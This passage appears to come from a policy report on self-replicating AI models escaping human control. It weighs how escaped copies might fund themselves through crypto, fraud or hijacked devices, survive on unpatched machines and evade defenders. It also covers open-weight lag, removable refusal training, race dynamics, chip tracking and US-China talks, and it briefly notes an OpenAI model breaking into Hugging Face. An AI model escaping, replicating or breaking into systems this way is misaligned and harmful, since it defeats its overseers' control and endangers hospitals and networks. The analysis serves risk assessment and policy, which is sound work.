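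Current models may not be able to earn money reliably. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI system running a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

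These are small tests of honest business, and they provide little evidence about fraud. But defrauding someone once is much easier than paying for servers every week while banks and cloud providers close suspicious accounts. A copy that earned nothing for a week would need $2,016 in savings to stay online.

Cryptocurrency could let an agent pay for hardware without a bank account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may have their own cryptocurrency wallets. "Unstoppable" seems too strong for an agent that rents its hardware, because the provider can switch off the machine even if the agent can pay. To survive that, the agent would need several providers willing to accept its money, and copies on more than one of them.

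Making money from hijacked devices can also take little intelligence. According to Krebs on Security, XCPE's operators sold criminals access to the infected boxes, used them for advertising fraud, and rented out their owners' internet connections through residential proxy services. But this business needs customers and intermediaries, who are easier to find than the devices. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of web addresses that investigators had linked to one residential proxy service. A population of copies that sold access to its devices would have to deal with similar companies, and investigators could start with those.

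### How quickly a copy would fall behind

Escaped copies would also have to cope with defenders whose own models keep improving. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, it grows about sevenfold in a year. An escaped model that could complete eight-hour tasks half the time would then face models that could complete tasks of about 55 hours just as often. Defenders could use those models to find and fix flaws before the escaped model found them.

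The copies could try to keep up with the best models by downloading newer open-weight ones, which are usually only a few months behind. This would make them more capable, but each replacement would have different weights and perhaps different tendencies. Only the notes and software passed from one model to the next might remain of the original system, and that line of copies would end if a new model refused to continue the work.

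An outdated model might still survive for a long time on machines that nobody updates. The Conficker worm was still present more than a decade after Microsoft fixed the flaw it first used. Being outdated is therefore a better reason to doubt that escaped copies could take over important institutions than to expect them to disappear.

### What a slow, scattered population could do

The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the harm from autonomous replication could range from the annoyance of a particularly bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks. It also warns that replication may be especially hard to reverse.

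Anthropic's experiment with 15 TV boxes gives some idea of what household devices could contribute. If 1.3 million boxes, the size of XCPE, worked in groups of 15 and each group produced the same 0.39 tokens per second, they would generate about 34,000 tokens per second, or 2.9 million answers of 1,000 tokens each day, though each answer would take about 43 minutes. This is a generous estimate, since the boxes in a real outbreak would be in different homes and would have to exchange data over the internet.

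A population like this could write large amounts of spam or fraudulent email. It would be much worse at breaking into a well-defended company, where an attack might need hundreds of decisions, each depending on the result of the last. Two hundred answers in sequence would take about six days, and the defenders might have changed the system by then. Copies on data-centre chips would be far more dangerous, but there are fewer such machines and their owners usually watch them more closely.

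Some attacks require very little reasoning. Kimwolf's operators used its devices to flood websites and networks with traffic until they stopped responding, and Krebs on Security describes these attacks as record-breaking. A slow model that controlled enough devices could do the same, because it would only have to choose a target.

Which machines a worm reaches can matter more than how many it reaches. Conficker infected more than 800 computers in Sheffield's hospitals and grounded French military aircraft because crews couldn't download their flight plans. The NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion in damage. A self-replicating model could plausibly cause harm on this scale if it reached poorly protected hospitals or factories, and it might do so with fairly few copies. The evidence for anything worse, such as a permanent loss of human control, is much weaker. Harm of that kind would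 require the copies to survive and to gain money, hardware and skill faster than everyone trying to stop them.

### A worm that people release and a model that acts alone

Most of the evidence supports concern about people deliberately releasing self-replicating models. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from a model that replicates without being instructed to, and think that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release one. The experts who spoke to Live Science were also more worried about criminals using agents than about AI getting out of control.

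A person can supply the model's weights, instructions and money for its first servers, and can start again with an improved version if defenders remove every copy. An advanced commercial model acting alone would first have to copy its weights out of the system that hosts them, or recreate them, and then find enough hardware to run on. It would also need a reason to try, and unprompted attempts have been rare.

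Human involvement can make an outbreak easier to stop, though. Criminals who want to make money usually keep some control over their software, which gives police a server to seize or a payment to trace, and sometimes a person to arrest. Someone who released a model only to cause damage would not need to keep control of it. This looks like the most worrying case that people could bring about with current technology, because the model would have human help at the start and its copies would need no instructions afterwards.

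A population of agents could also keep running after it is no longer needed, without anyone intending harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that continue to use resources and take actions without oversight after a company believes it has shut them down. If the agents had spread across several organisations' systems, no single organisation would have the authority to shut them all down. The company that first deployed them could still be responsible for what they did.

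## Can limits hold when agents are profitable and weights are public?

Every restriction discussed so far costs somebody money, and some would fail if a single capable developer ignored them. The developers who would have to comply are competing for a very large market, and some of them publish their models' weights.

### The demand for agents

Customers can already buy agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts its user connects, and it can start these tasks without being prompted. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had signed up for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half.

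Programmers are especially heavy users. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's growth past $65 billion in annualised revenue to coding and agent work.

The companies also use agents to build their next models. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much research, partly because the computing power available for experiments also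 rose.

More than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed and that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A rule requiring regular human approval would therefore disrupt less work now than in a year or two. That advantage is already shrinking. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work.

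### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers, close accounts, fix failed safeguards and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. A website can delete its own copy of the files, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

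How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

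Other estimates are mostly longer. They come from AISI; Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the forum post *How far behind are open models?*; and *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
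| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

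The difference between public and private test results suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because some of the questions are in the training data. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had never published.

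It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Epoch AI's average gap grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

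All of these estimates are under a year. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. These comparisons all start from public release, so the preparation time is somewhat longer if a company tests a model for months before releasing it.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights late in training, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI says this training is often easy to reverse. The recent open-weight models it tested rarely refused, so its testers had little need to reverse it.

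CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten attack-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested only what users could get by changing their prompts. People who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of how it performs on such tests.

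*Deep Ignorance* found in experiments with biology that filtering the training data has a longer-lasting effect than training a model to refuse, but nobody has a comparable filter for planning. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that some users will use the model without its refusals.

A ban on publishing capable weights would avoid this problem but would also take away some benefits of open models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

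Open models are also popular. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The US government debated a ban that summer and decided against it. Its voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk reportedly cover only closed models, so open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are out, get less scrutiny before release.

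### Would restraint only hand the lead to a rival?

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. The speed of open-weight developers strengthens this argument. By Raschka's figures, if a leading company paused for six months, anyone might be able to download a model as good as its own by the end of the pause.

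In a simple game that models the problem, two developers each choose to hold back or to race. The numbers below are one developer's hypothetical payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns one unit more whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 by holding back. A shared rule changes this if breaking it is costly enough. If *q* is the chance of catching a violator and *F* is the penalty, holding back is the better choice when

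*q* × *F* > 1

If a violation has a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain from the violation to deter a company. California's law allows a fine of at most a million dollars per violation, which would be far too small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

Some developers may instead fear an accident so much that racing alone is worth only 2 to them. Such a developer will hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. It needs no penalty, but it does need a reliable way to check that the rival is holding back. Anthropic describes its position in roughly these terms. In June it said that it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable slowdown.

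Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes the competition argument should press governments hard for stronger rules, and they think Anthropic does less of this than its own argument implies it should. That seems right, since the argument is only a reason against one company stopping alone.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

A shared rule needs something that inspectors can count, and chips are the obvious choice. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of those chips. A few governments could therefore track nearly all new supply, though they would have more trouble finding the chips that companies already own. Smuggling is also a problem. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted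 Nvidia chips.

Inspectors would also have to find out what people use the chips for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips. If a secret run uses a fraction *k* of the registered chips and each of them has recorded it, the chance that a sample of *n* chips reveals the run is

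1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*

A sample of 300 chips gives a 95% chance of detecting a run that uses 1% of the chips. Unregistered chips never enter the sample, so the method works only if governments also track chip supply.

Such records could help enforce Cohen's proposed ban on capable long-term planners. An inspector could use them to check how far into the future a model's training counted rewards, which no test of the finished model reveals. Companies and governments would be very reluctant to show the records to a rival, because they also contain valuable training methods that their owners most want to protect. They might accept a neutral inspector or a secure facility that reports only whether a training run broke the rules, but someone would first have to set up an arrangement that both sides trusted.

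Reporting rules generally apply above a set amount of training compute. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies to models above 10²⁶. But estimates collected by Epoch AI show that compute is becoming a poor guide to ability. The scores below come from its index of general capability, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart.

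| Model | Weights | Training operations (estimated) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The European compute threshold would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. Kimi K2.5 also matches Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

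Smaller runs are also easier to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100, training Kimi K2.5 in 60 days would take about 2,800 chips, and training Grok 4 in the same time would take about 240,000. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the first run needs about 4 megawatts and the second about 340. The larger site would be easy to spot from satellite images or electricity use, while the smaller one would look like an ordinary data centre.

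### What a limit on training leaves out

As Osogami pointed out, a limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute used to run a finished model, which can be cheap. AISI tested several models on a simulated attack against a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

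Extra computation has limits. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the attack's 32 steps and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2. But when a model fails only some of the time, cheap retries can make up for a lot of missing training, and no rule about training would reveal those retries.

Small models weaken the controls further. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the best models by a year or less. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, a small open-weight model on a single chip did as well as GPT-5.4. A register of chips could not plausibly cover every machine able to run such a model.

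Compute thresholds can still give governments several months' warning of new abilities, which have tended to appear first in the largest models. They are much less useful for stopping an ability from spreading once somebody knows how to produce it with little compute.

### Where governments stand

Any effective agreement would have to include the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the most capable models. The two countries' leaders discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials held a first formal dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

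After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

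Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

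None of these announcements limits long-term planning or replication. The incident channel could still help in an outbreak, because copies of a model could cross borders within hours and each government might suspect the other of releasing them. It would work only if people on both ends could recognise the problem and had the authority to act.

Other efforts are broader but weaker. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States,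 China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading countries could set useful testing standards, but it couldn't settle the competition between them.

Chinese researchers have done some of the technical work that an agreement would need. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk framework with yellow lines, beyond which developers should strengthen safeguards, and red lines, beyond which they should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory has tested recent models against such lines for seven risks, including self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and most stayed below the yellow line for replication, but some reasoning models crossed it. These results predate the replication experiments of 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it is evidence that concern about self-replication is not limited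 to Western researchers.

### Which limits need everyone?

Some restrictions fail if a single capable developer breaks them. Others protect whoever adopts them, even if nobody else does.

| Restriction | Who has to comply |
|---|---|
| Not building capable long-term planners | Every developer able to build one |
| Pausing development | Every developer near the frontier |
| Keeping a dangerous ability out of open-weight models | Every developer with that ability |
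| Tracking advanced chips | The few countries that produce them, and large buyers |
| Checking who rents hardware | Most large cloud providers |
| Training with shorter horizons, as in MONA | Each developer, for its own models |
| Securing weights | Each developer, for its own models |
| Hardening devices and networks | Each owner or manufacturer |

The first three are fragile even when most developers mean well. If ten companies each independently have a 95% chance of keeping a promise for a year, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%. For open weights, one failure is permanent. A pause is easier to repair, because a developer that breaks it can stop again, but its rivals may have resumed by then.

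These rules can still give defenders time even if only some developers follow them. If the only developers willing to publish models with a dangerous ability are six months behind the leaders, defenders have six months to work on the measures at the bottom of the table, such as repairing software and replacing insecure devices, which don't require any agreement between rivals.

Securing weights and changing how a company trains its models fall somewhere in between. A company that does both greatly reduces the chance that its own model will escape or resist control, but it does nothing about a rival's model and may lose customers to it. Shared rules would reduce this disadvantage. They could start with a small group of countries, because a company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules wherever it is based. This gives governments leverage over companies that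 sell access to their models, but little over a developer that gives its weights away and has nothing to sell there.
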